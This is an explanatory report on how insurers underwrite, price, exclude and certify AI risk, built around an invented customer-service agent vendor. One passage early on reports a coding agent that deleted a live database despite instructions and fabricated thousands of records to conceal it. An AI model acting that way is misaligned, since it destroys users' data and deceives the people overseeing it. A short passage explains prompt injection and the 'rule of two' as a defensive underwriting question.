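# How insurers shape the management of AI risk: underwriting, pricing and the choice of evaluators

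## How an insurance policy can change what a company does

Insurance for AI risk is a contract in which an insurer, in return for a fixed premium, promises to pay for certain losses that AI systems cause, such as those from a chatbot giving customers false information or a coding tool deleting a database. Both companies that build AI systems and companies that use them want this cover, and some established insurers and a growing number of start-ups sell it. Much of the interest in it comes from people who care more about safety than about compensation. An insurer that has to pay for a company's AI failures has a reason to ask how the company prevents them, and some power to insist on changes. Scholars disagree about how often insurers use that power and whether using it makes anyone safer.

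Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to other people, and usually its legal fees, while first-party insurance covers damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or business. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents of both sorts. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour, which was a liability loss because the airline owed the money to a customer. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told to change nothing, then made up some 4,000 records to hide the deletion. The database's owner suffered a first-party loss, but if the owner had sued Replit, the same event would have become a liability claim against Replit.

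A liability insurer usually controls the lawsuit as well as paying for it. Baker and Swedloff (2013) explain in *Regulation by Liability Insurance* that the standard contract gives the insurer the right to defend a claim and to settle it without the policyholder's consent, though large organisations tend to buy policies on other terms. Someone who sues a small company therefore often faces an insurer that has fought hundreds of similar cases.

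Three more terms determine how much the insurer must pay. The limit is the most it will pay. The retention is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays itself. An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from the cover.

### An invented vendor

Suppose a company with 40 employees, $6 million in yearly revenue and $3 million in assets sells an AI agent for customer service. (An AI agent is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight.) The agent answers messages from hotel guests, explains cancellation terms and issues refunds. The vendor built it on a model rented from a much larger AI company. A hotel chain wants the agent in all its hotels, and its contract requires the vendor to carry $10 million of liability cover for the agent's mistakes. The vendor looks for a policy with a $10 million limit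 and a $250,000 retention.

The chain's demand for proof of insurance is reasonable, because a vendor's own promise to pay may not be enough. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that some AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover whatever the customer loses, to keep up their sales. But a company with $3 million can pay no more than $3 million, whatever it has promised. Proof of insurance shows that a richer company, the insurer, would help cover a loss. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) attributes the current boom in AI insurance start-ups to this kind of sale, in which a young vendor has to win over a large client that cannot judge the technology.

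Here is who would pay for losses of different sizes, ignoring lawyers' fees and assuming that the vendor can spend all its assets on damages. The $250,000 retention doesn't count toward the insurer's $10 million limit, so the insurer covers the part of a loss between $250,000 and $10.25 million.

| Loss the vendor owes | Vendor pays, no policy | Unpaid, no policy | Vendor pays, with policy | Insurer pays | Unpaid, with policy |
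|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 | $100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $2 million | $2 million | 0 | $250,000 | $1.75 million | 0 |
| $8 million | $3 million | $5 million | $250,000 | $7.75 million | 0 |
| $20 million | $3 million | $17 million | $3 million | $10 million | $7 million |

The policy benefits the hotel chain considerably, and it also changes what the vendor stands to lose. An $8 million mistake would have put the vendor out of business, but with the policy it costs the vendor $250,000. The insurer, which previously had no stake in the agent, could now lose up to $10 million on it.

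### Who takes part

The larger company that trained the underlying model is the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are developers in this sense. A deployer uses a model in its product or its work. The vendor is a deployer, and so is the hotel chain, which puts the vendor's agent in front of guests. (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues reserve a separate name, downstream developer, for firms like the vendor.)

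The vendor will probably never deal directly with the insurer that would pay its claims. It will first hire a broker, who acts for the buyer, takes the application to several insurers and compares their offers. One of those offers may come from an underwriting agency, a specialist firm that an insurer has authorised to underwrite on its behalf, which means deciding whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. Such agencies are common in new lines of insurance, where insurers lack the technical knowledge. The insurer still pays the claims, so how carefully an agency selects clients depends a good deal on how the insurer pays it.

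Reinsurers sell insurance to insurers. An insurer that passes part of its risk to a reinsurer can offer larger policies than it could afford alone. Reinsurers worry especially about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. AI carries a lot of this risk. According to figures that Trout and colleagues cite, three developers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week.

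The last party is the evaluator, an outside firm that tests or audits an AI system. Some evaluators are red-teamers, who attack the system to find out how it fails. By one estimate, more than 500 firms in the United Kingdom sell services of this general kind, and few if any hold a certificate from the national accreditation body. Trout and colleagues point out that an evaluator that passes a dangerous system may lose some reputation but does not pay for the damage. They expect insurers to hold evaluators to a higher standard because insurers do pay for it. Trout, the lead author, works for an AI insurance start-up.

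### Three obstacles

Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. Once insured, the hotel vendor might stop paying a person to review the agent's larger refunds. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the effect grows with the amount of cover.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier applicants to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. For example, suppose two owners each have a voice agent that gives financial advice, one with filters on its answers and a human supervisor, the other with neither. If the insurer charges both owners the average price, the careful owner finds it too expensive and leaves, and the price no longer covers the risk of the careless owner who remains. Such differences in safeguards are easy to miss from outside. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment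 in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several developers' models. The models were of similar ability and age, but the results varied enormously, apparently because some developers had better safeguards.

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Without insurance, the hotel vendor loses the same $3 million whether its agent does $4 million of harm or $40 million. An essay in Noema gives the extreme example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company long before the death toll got that high, and the company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the point of bankruptcy.

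The first two obstacles are problems for insurers, and moral hazard is a problem that insurance creates. Some companies are already judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages they might owe. Insurance might help with this, since an insurer that promises $10 million has to keep the capital to pay it.

### What an insurer can do about it

Insurers have long worked on moral hazard and adverse selection, and they use much the same tools across trades. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue described most of these tools in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), and a condensed version from the Cato Institute gives the older examples in this list.

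- Refusing cover. Where a contract, a lender or a law requires insurance, a refusal can shut a company out of its market; without a policy the hotel vendor loses the hotel chain. An insurer can also refuse one kind of loss by exclusion. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), argues that American insurers already regulate AI by withdrawing from it, and cites a news report that state officials had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. As a spur to safety a blanket exclusion is poor, because careful and careless companies lose their cover alike.
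- Requiring safeguards. The insurer might agree to cover the hotel agent only if a person approves every refund above $500.
- Pricing by risk. American car insurers often took 20 percent off the premium for drivers who installed a tracking device against theft. Unlike a requirement, a discount leaves the choice with the policyholder, who will buy the precaution if it costs less than it saves.
- Leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. That is what the vendor's $250,000 retention is for. A larger one would keep the vendor more alert and protect it less.
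- Inspecting, before the policy starts or while it runs. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built. An AI insurer can have red-teamers try to trick the agent into granting refunds, which, as Trout remarks, is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power plant.
- Choosing service firms. Car insurers often decide which garage does the repair, and environmental insurers control which contractor cleans up a spill. After an AI failure somebody has to find the cause and fix the system, and the insurer may want a say in who does it.
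- Contesting claims. Checking every statement in every application costs a lot. Many insurers take the answers on trust and go back over them only when a claim arrives. If the vendor wrote that a person approves large refunds, and it turns out that nobody did, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy and pay nothing. The threat encourages honest answers. It also tempts insurers to ask vague questions that leave them a way out, an abuse that Ben-Shahar and Logue would leave to the courts.

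Beyond their work with individual clients, some insurers pay for safety research and lobby for stricter public rules, which Baker and Swedloff also count as regulation. American car insurers, for example, run an institute that crash-tests cars and rates their safety.

### Are insurers regulators?

Ben-Shahar and Logue concluded from these tools that insurers can act as private regulators, and sometimes do the job better than government, because they have better information and face competition. Economists, by contrast, usually treat insurance as a threat to safety because of moral hazard. Suppose a filter on the hotel agent's answers costs the vendor $20,000 a year and reduces the insurer's average yearly payout by $50,000. An insurer that knows this can require the filter and take $40,000 off the premium. The vendor comes out $20,000 ahead and the insurer $10,000, and a rival insurer that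 doesn't know about the filter cannot match the price. Once the policy is signed, the insurer keeps the savings from any further drop in covered losses, so it has a reason to keep coaching its client. Government inspectors see only a small sample of what companies do and are not paid by results. Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence comes from workers' compensation, the American system that makes employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. There is some direct evidence that workplaces, especially larger ones, became safer when insurers tied each employer's premium to its own injury record. But workplace injuries are about as favourable a case as one could pick, because they are frequent, hard to hide and clearly the employer's responsibility to pay for, and few AI failures are like that.

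Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, call this view the "regulation thesis", and in 2022 they argued that it overstates what insurance can achieve. In the filter example, a vendor with no insurance and enough money to cover its own losses would have bought the filter unprompted, since spending $20,000 would have saved it $50,000. Insurance removed that reason, and the insurer's requirement restored it. They think most of what insurers do is like this. It limits the harm that insurance would otherwise cause, so calling it loss prevention is too generous. Reducing a client's risk below the level it would have had with no insurance is much harder, and they think insurers face serious obstacles in trying, though they do not deny that it sometimes happens.

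How much this weakens the case for AI insurance depends on how careful the company would have been without insurance. The hotel vendor has limited assets. If most of the harm that the filter prevents comes from losses above $3 million, the uninsured vendor would save perhaps $15,000 a year by installing it. That is less than the filter costs, so the vendor would not install it. An insurer with $10 million at stake would require it. Trout argues more generally that insurance reduces harm where companies had too little reason to take care without it and the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

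All of this assumes that the insurer knows the filter works. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will know this, at least for chatbots and agents. Few AI incidents become public, there is little agreement on which safeguards work, and most insurers are unlikely to employ people who could examine a complex AI system. An insurer could hire outside experts, but brokers and clients would press it to keep the examination short, and a stricter insurer risks losing the client to a laxer one. Something like this happened in cyber insurance, where most premiums came to depend on a client's revenue or industry, and clients with good security got little reward for it.

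Schwarcz and Wolff raise another concern, which would apply even if insurers were experts. A liability insurer pays only when a claim succeeds, so it can cut its costs either by making the hotel agent safer or by making the vendor harder to sue. Trout, who wrote partly in response to them and is much more hopeful, grants that lawyers are sometimes a safer investment for a liability insurer than preventing harm.

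## Deciding which AI losses to cover

An insurer has a reason to ask about a client's AI safeguards only if it would have to pay when they fail, and most business policies don't make clear whether it would. They predate the ordinary use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and seldom mention it. An insurer can keep the old wording and pay for any AI losses that fall within it, which the trade calls silent cover. It can instead exclude AI losses, or sell affirmative cover, which names them and charges for them. Some insurers take a middle course and set a sublimit, which caps payments for AI losses at a small part of the policy's full limit.

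### What the old policies pay for

A company usually holds several policies, each for a different kind of harm. General liability cover pays when the company injures someone or damages their property. It also pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some invasions of privacy. Errors and omissions (E&O) cover pays when the company's faulty work costs a client money. Cyber cover pays for losses from hacking and leaked data, and directors and officers (D&O) cover pays for lawsuits against the company's managers.

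*"A-Eye" On Coverage* (Childress, 2026), which the law firm Jones Day wrote for policyholders, argues that many of these policies should pay for AI losses as they stand. For instance, general liability cover would often apply to an accident with a self-driving vehicle. An article in the National Law Review describes insurers' counterarguments. A general liability insurer might deny that harm from an AI system counts as an accident, and an E&O insurer might argue that relying on a model's output is not a professional service. The article adds that many insurers are already amending cyber policies to exclude AI-specific risks such as biased algorithms and manipulated models.

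The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, checked whether eight lines of corporate insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. CSIS reports that cover was available in 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in nine more. Many of the gaps are unsurprising because each line covers only a few kinds of harm, but they mean a company can't assume that one of its policies will pay for an AI loss.

Silent cover also gives the insurer very little influence over how a client manages AI risk. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. These insurers may have to pay for losses caused by a client's AI agent without having asked whether the client uses one.

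### The standard exclusions

American insurers take much of their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Three new ISO endorsements, which are pages that change a standard policy, took effect in January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use them. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed their full text.

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes, if they arise out of generative AI |
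|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three forms define generative AI in the same words, which cover any trained machine-learning system that has "the ability to create content or responses", whether as text, pictures, sound, video or code. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a model that can write text seems to fall within it even if the company only uses the model to sort mail. An older program that scores loan applications probably falls outside it, though "responses" is a vague word and a court might disagree.

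The phrase "arising out of" may matter more than the definition. The insurer may not have to show that AI was the only cause of the harm, according to a second article in the National Law Review. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the whole claim.

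W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. A defendant might lose cover merely because the plaintiff alleges that AI was involved. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, reproduces the clause. The clause's examples include inadequate staff training on AI, any product that incorporates AI, and the failure to spot content that someone else made with AI. Under that last item, an accountant who sends a client's money to a fraudster after a deepfaked phone call could lose cover without having used AI.

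Berkley's definition is also wider, covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It would include the loan-scoring program and most fraud filters. The Hunton lawyers doubt that the brokers, claims handlers and judges who have to apply the definition will understand it the same way.

### The hotel vendor's old policies

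The hotel vendor would probably have bought ordinary insurance before it built an agent. Suppose it has a general liability policy and an E&O policy, each with a $2 million limit and, for simplicity, no retention. The table shows who would pay for four mishaps, first under the old wording, then with CG 40 47 added to the general liability policy, and then with Berkley's clause added to the E&O policy as well.

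| Mishap | Damages | Old wording | With CG 40 47 | With Berkley's clause too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents generous cancellation terms, and the chain recovers the cost from the vendor | $1.5 million | E&O insurer | E&O insurer | Vendor |
| The agent tells a guest with an allergy that a dish contains no nuts | $800,000 | General liability insurer | Vendor | Vendor |
| The agent wrongly tells other hotels that a guest is a thief | $300,000 | General liability insurer | Vendor | Vendor |
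| The vendor's technician drops a screen on someone's foot | $50,000 | General liability insurer | General liability insurer | General liability insurer |

The "old wording" column shows an optimistic outcome, because the general liability insurer could call the agent's advice about the dish a professional service and refuse to pay. The vendor could dispute that refusal under the old wording, but would have almost no case after the exclusions. If the insurer had chosen the narrower CG 40 48, only the loss from the false accusation of theft would have shifted to the vendor.

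The ISO forms have a limited effect on the vendor's main business, because general liability cover was never likely to pay for an invented refund policy, which costs money but injures nobody. Berkley's clause is the greater danger to the vendor, because its examples expressly include promises made by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent".

Injured people lose as well. If the guest with the allergy died and the damages came to $5 million, the old policy's $2 million and the vendor's $3 million in assets would just cover them. With CG 40 47 in place, $2 million would go unpaid. The vendor could not pass much of the loss back to the developer of the underlying model either. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the vendor spends $200,000 a year on a model under such terms, it can recover no more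 than $200,000, even if the model was at fault. (OpenAI and several other developers do protect customers against intellectual property claims.)

### How many policies carry an exclusion

State regulators review the wording of many commercial policies, so their records show which insurers want the option to exclude AI. CSIS counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The news site The Information reported in April that regulators had approved over 80 percent of requests for AI exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

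A second count from the same month is much lower. Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, found that regulators had approved a little over 41 percent of generative AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1 percent. These figures appear in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from Big "I", an association of insurance agents. The rest were presumably still awaiting a decision, in which case both counts could be right. The few rejections mostly concerned overly broad wording, missing definitions, conflicts with state AI laws, and clauses that freed the insurer from defending its client in court.

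By July 31 there were 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force. Rosanes takes these numbers from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. They are counts of filings, so an insurer that files the same form in 30 states can appear 30 times, and an approved form may never be added to any customer's policy. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), relies on the same 2,369 records, so its headline about commercial general liability (CGL) policies goes well beyond the evidence.

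Nobody seems to know how many policies carry an exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management (2026) in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Big "I" describes an approved form as a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters may add only to riskier clients' policies. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells cover for the resulting gap, had predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the ISO forms immediately. That looks too high. But the broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that CG 40 47 has begun to appear on policies, and Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co, in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how far insurers will go.

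Insurers have commercial reasons to avoid broad AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that such exclusions make a policy harder to sell when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Lam defends the exclusion forms by arguing that without them an underwriter might refuse the client altogether.

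### One model, thousands of claims

Insurers exclude AI partly because they don't know what to charge for covering it. Losses from chatbots and similar systems have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so an average is nearly useless. Better data would help insurers set prices. Accumulation risk is harder to fix, because it would remain even if the insurer knew the exact chance of each loss.

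Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be between $4 million and $16 million, and an insurer with $20 million set aside would run short less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same model, and the 1 percent is the chance of a fault that hits them all. The average is still $10 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $1 billion. Spreading the clients evenly over three models, each with its own 1 percent chance of a fault, cuts the loss in a bad year to about $333 million and makes bad years about three times as common. AI insurers are in roughly this position today, since three developers supply most deployments. Insuring clients in different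 industries doesn't help much, because a hospital and a hotel chain may well use the same model.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports his comments, citing the Financial Times.

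Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers sell affirmative cover and, for now, exclude losses that arise from failures of upstream model providers. This could encourage care, because the losses that stay insured would be those the vendor can do something about. The hotel vendor can't repair the developer's model, but it can filter the agent's answers and limit its refunds. However, it will be hard to separate the developer's failures from the vendor's. If the developer updates its model, the agent starts inventing refund terms and the vendor has no filter to stop it, both companies contributed to the loss. The vendor's insurer might blame the developer for nearly everything. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, advises buyers to ask whether a policy defines how to decide that AI caused a loss, or leaves the insurer to decide when a claim comes in.

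### What is on sale

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, mostly in modest amounts. Specialist products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client, according to CSIS. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January (Armilla, 2026). Lloyd's underwriters back its policy, which covers an agent's wrong decisions, false or defamatory output, leaks of private data, and damage to other people's property. Newsmax reported in March 2026 that Armilla tests models for weaknesses before covering them.

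Testudo designed its policy for companies that build other firms' generative AI into their operations. The policy covers clients' financial losses, copyright and libel claims, injury, property damage and disclosure of protected data. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Testudo planned before launch to offer the policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits". Skipping such audits makes the policy easier to buy, but Testudo also learns less about the companies it insures.

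HSB, part of the German group Munich Re, offers AI liability cover for small and midsized businesses. It pays for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's use of AI, the same categories that CG 40 47 excludes. HSB advertises it as an answer to the ISO exclusions and sells it through partner insurers, which add it to their own policies, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*.

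| Insurer | Limit | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | $25 million per client, $5 million per model | Declines medical diagnosis and mental health applications |
| Testudo | $9.25 million | Planned to exclude AI developers, and vendors that sell or customise AI systems |
| HSB | Partner insurers may approve up to $100,000 themselves | No listed cover for clients' purely financial losses |

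Armilla's limit per model comes from its product page, and HSB's figure comes from Jones, in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. Testudo's figure is less certain because it comes from an unsigned online market map by AgentInsured (2026).

Munich Re covers both companies that design AI models and companies that use them, and it insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works, links its cover to certification. Some general insurers have also moved towards covering AI. CFC, a specialist in cyber insurance, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026.

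The hotel vendor, which needs $10 million of cover, would have some trouble buying it. Testudo's planned restrictions would exclude the vendor because it has turned a rented model into its own product. HSB's cover is far too small and omits the refund mistakes that worry the hotel chain most. Armilla covers an agent's mistakes, but the vendor may get no more than $5 million there because it has one agent on one model. It would probably have to stack policies from several insurers. AgentInsured reports that stacked policies can total $50 million or more for buyers with strong records of how they manage their AI.

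### Who insists on insurance

An insurer can impose conditions only on a company that needs its cover. CSIS gives an example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Most owners stopped taking the cargo, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Insurers had this power because nearly all major oil ports refuse uninsured ships.

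For AI, the pressure comes mainly from customers. Business customers routinely turn away suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant insurance, so the hotel vendor has to care what an insurer thinks. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy corporate insurance, more than 90 percent said they needed cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. But most companies had not bought an AI policy by November 2026, and many had lost the AI cover they used to have, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

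Contracts often ask for insurance in general terms, and a policy that excludes AI may appear to satisfy them. A customer who asks only for "general liability insurance" might receive a valid certificate for a policy that pays nothing when an AI agent hurts someone. The hotel chain avoided this problem by demanding cover specifically for the agent's mistakes. Suppliers face risks too. Gallagher warns construction firms that the CG 40 47 exclusion could leave them in breach of their contracts, weaken their bids and affect their standing with project owners who screen bidders in advance.

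Investors could make the same demand before they fund a company, but there is little public sign that they do. The law could be the strongest source of demand. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power. Without such a law, a company rich enough to pay for its own accidents can ignore an insurer's conditions. Insurers also will not sell the largest developers nearly as much cover as they might need.

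### Care without cover

The withdrawal that CSIS complains of is worse for safety than good affirmative cover, but an exclusion can make a company more careful than silent cover would. Suppose a simple check on the hotel agent's answers costs $5,000 a year and would reduce the vendor's expected losses by $15,000 a year if it had no insurance. With silent cover, the old insurer would bear most of those losses and would not know enough to ask for the check, so the vendor has little reason to buy it. After an exclusion, the vendor bears the losses itself, and buying the check saves it $10,000 a year on average.

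This works only if the vendor reads its renewal documents. A company that doesn't know it has lost its cover will take no more care than before, and Kenneally thinks most are in that position. The vendor also has only $3 million to lose, so it still wouldn't pay for the $20,000 filter.

The exclusions treat careful and careless uses of AI alike, so a builder that uses AI to investigate accidents on its sites may lose cover for a later injury if the investigation contributed to it. A business can reduce this risk by using less AI, which also means fewer AI accidents, but it may become more dangerous if it gives up an AI safety check.

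Replacement cover would change these incentives, but it is scarce for contractors. When ISO wrote cyber risks out of general liability policies, separate cyber insurance was already on the market. Trades Coverage found no such separate AI cover for contractors from insurers whose forms the states approve, though HSB's small add-on may be a partial exception. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to reward good practice instead of excluding AI. Insuraviews expects some insurers to restore cover for AI that the client has disclosed and an outsider can audit.

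## Checking an applicant with questionnaires, certificates and tests

An insurer that sells affirmative AI cover has to tell careful applicants from careless ones before it issues a policy. It can ask them questions, rely on a certificate from an auditor, or have someone test the AI system. Many insurers do none of these. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, reports that technology companies can buy ordinary E&O cover with an AI endorsement from several well-known insurers. These insurers look at revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, and nobody examines the AI.

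### Questionnaires

A questionnaire is the cheapest evidence, because neither side has to hire anybody. The questions in this table are based on suggestions by Trout and colleagues, and the hotel vendor gave the answers.

| Subject | Question | The vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does the agent recommend actions or carry them out? | It sends messages and issues refunds itself |
| Oversight | When does a person step in? | Before any refund above $500 |
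| Access | What can the agent read, and which tools can it use? | Guests' bookings and the refund system |
| Logs | What records does the company keep? | Every message and refund, for a year |
| People | Who is responsible for AI risk, and what can that person do about it? | The chief engineer, who can switch the agent off |

Trout and colleagues think the questions about people are among the most useful. For example, an underwriter could ask the chief engineer about the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading text from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An agent with all three is open to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The agent might then follow an instruction to send out other people's data.

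The hotel agent breaks the rule because it reads messages from strangers, looks up their bookings, and sends replies and money. Most useful customer-service agents do much the same, so an underwriter who applied the rule strictly would refuse to insure nearly all of them. It makes more sense to ask how the vendor has limited each ability, for instance by letting the agent see only the booking of the guest it is talking to.

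Yes-or-no questions don't show how strong a defence is. Two vendors might both truthfully say that they have a defence against prompt injection, even though one has a filter that an inventive attacker can get around and the other has designed its agent so that outside text can never control what the agent does.

According to Trout and colleagues, policyholders also often answer incorrectly because they misunderstand the question or want the cover. The person who fills in the vendor's form may not know that the employee who reviewed the AI agent's proposed refunds left in March. An underwriter can reduce this problem by asking for numbers from the vendor's records, such as how many refunds above $500 the agent proposed last quarter and how many a person rejected. If the reviewer approved all 1,200 proposals, the agent may be excellent, or the reviewer may be clicking "approve" without reading.

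Underwriters may also be too trusting. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters who responded thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and good underwriters may have better clients than average, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

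Even an accurate questionnaire goes out of date, because insurers usually send one a year and the developer of the underlying model may release several new versions in that time. Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance team, says in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026) that "adding new underwriting questions is not sufficient".

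### What happened with multi-factor authentication

Cyber insurers had the same trouble with a much simpler question, whether applicants used multi-factor authentication (MFA). MFA requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber underwriting agency, recalls that applicants ticked "yes" but half the time had not set it up properly, though this is an impression rather than a measured rate.

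Insurers eventually insisted on MFA, but only after large losses. At first, competition for clients kept them lenient. Then ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, surged in 2020 and 2021. Premiums rose abruptly, insurers began to check what applicants told them, and most of the industry came to expect MFA, among other security measures. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could have spread MFA much earlier, and made the surge less severe, if reinsurers and supervisors had pressed for minimum requirements.

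It is harder to say whether losses fell as a result. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses among insured companies grew by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy grew by 250 percent. Insurers' requirements may have slowed the growth, or the companies that bought insurance may already have been more careful.

Their other evidence comes from loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims and legal defence. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the gap between the best five and the worst five widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that careful underwriting worked. But the best five are by definition those with the lowest loss ratios, so some gap would appear even if they had merely been lucky. An insurer can also lower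 its loss ratio by raising prices.

Neither piece of evidence isolates the effect of MFA. Many scholars doubt that cyber insurance has reduced harm overall, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurer will pay the ransom. Still, the history shows that insurers can require a safeguard as a condition of cover once they are worried enough.

Trout and colleagues suggest a comparable minimum requirement for AI agents, that an agent have access only to the tools and data it needs. This will be harder to check. Cyber underwriters can scan a company's internet-facing systems in minutes without its help. Someone who probes the hotel agent from outside might learn how easily it can be tricked but, as Proeve points out, would learn nothing about how much it is allowed to spend or when a person must approve a refund.

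### Certificates

When an applicant seeks a certificate, an auditor does the checking, and the applicant can show the result to several insurers and customers. The certificate also gives the insurer some protection later, because a client that let it lapse, or lied about having one, may have trouble collecting on a claim. CSIS hopes that standards of this kind will turn AI underwriting "from guesswork into engineering".

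Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks. ISO 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office that wrote the AI exclusions. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) comes from NIST, the US standards agency. STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, and AIUC-1 comes from the insurance start-up AIUC.

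| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI RMF | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate available | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Technical detail | Little | Moderate, all of it optional | A lot | A lot |
| Revised | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Every quarter |
| Passing depends on test scores | No | Nobody passes or fails | No | Yes |
| Hallucination | Not mentioned | A named risk, with recommended safeguards | Part of a general control for invalid output | Has its own safeguards and outside tests |

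A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. Suppose the hotel agent hallucinates terms in 2 percent of its answers about cancellations. The vendor could still get an ISO 42001 certificate, because the standard requires it to define and document how it checks the agent but sets no score the agent must reach. NIST recommends measuring and reducing hallucinations, but the vendor can ignore this advice. STAR for AI requires a check on the agent's output but also sets no required score.

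AIUC-1 goes further and calls for safeguards such as a filter that compares the agent's answers with the hotel's real terms, or citations that let guests check the answers themselves. An outside party must then test the agent for hallucinations at least every three months. The benchmark in force at the time determines whether 2 percent would be a failure.

This makes AIUC-1 the most informative of the four for an underwriter who wants to know how an agent behaves. It is also the most burdensome for the vendor, and two certificates issued a year apart may be based on quite different requirements. ISO 42001 changes slowly and suits almost any machine-learning system, including older ones.

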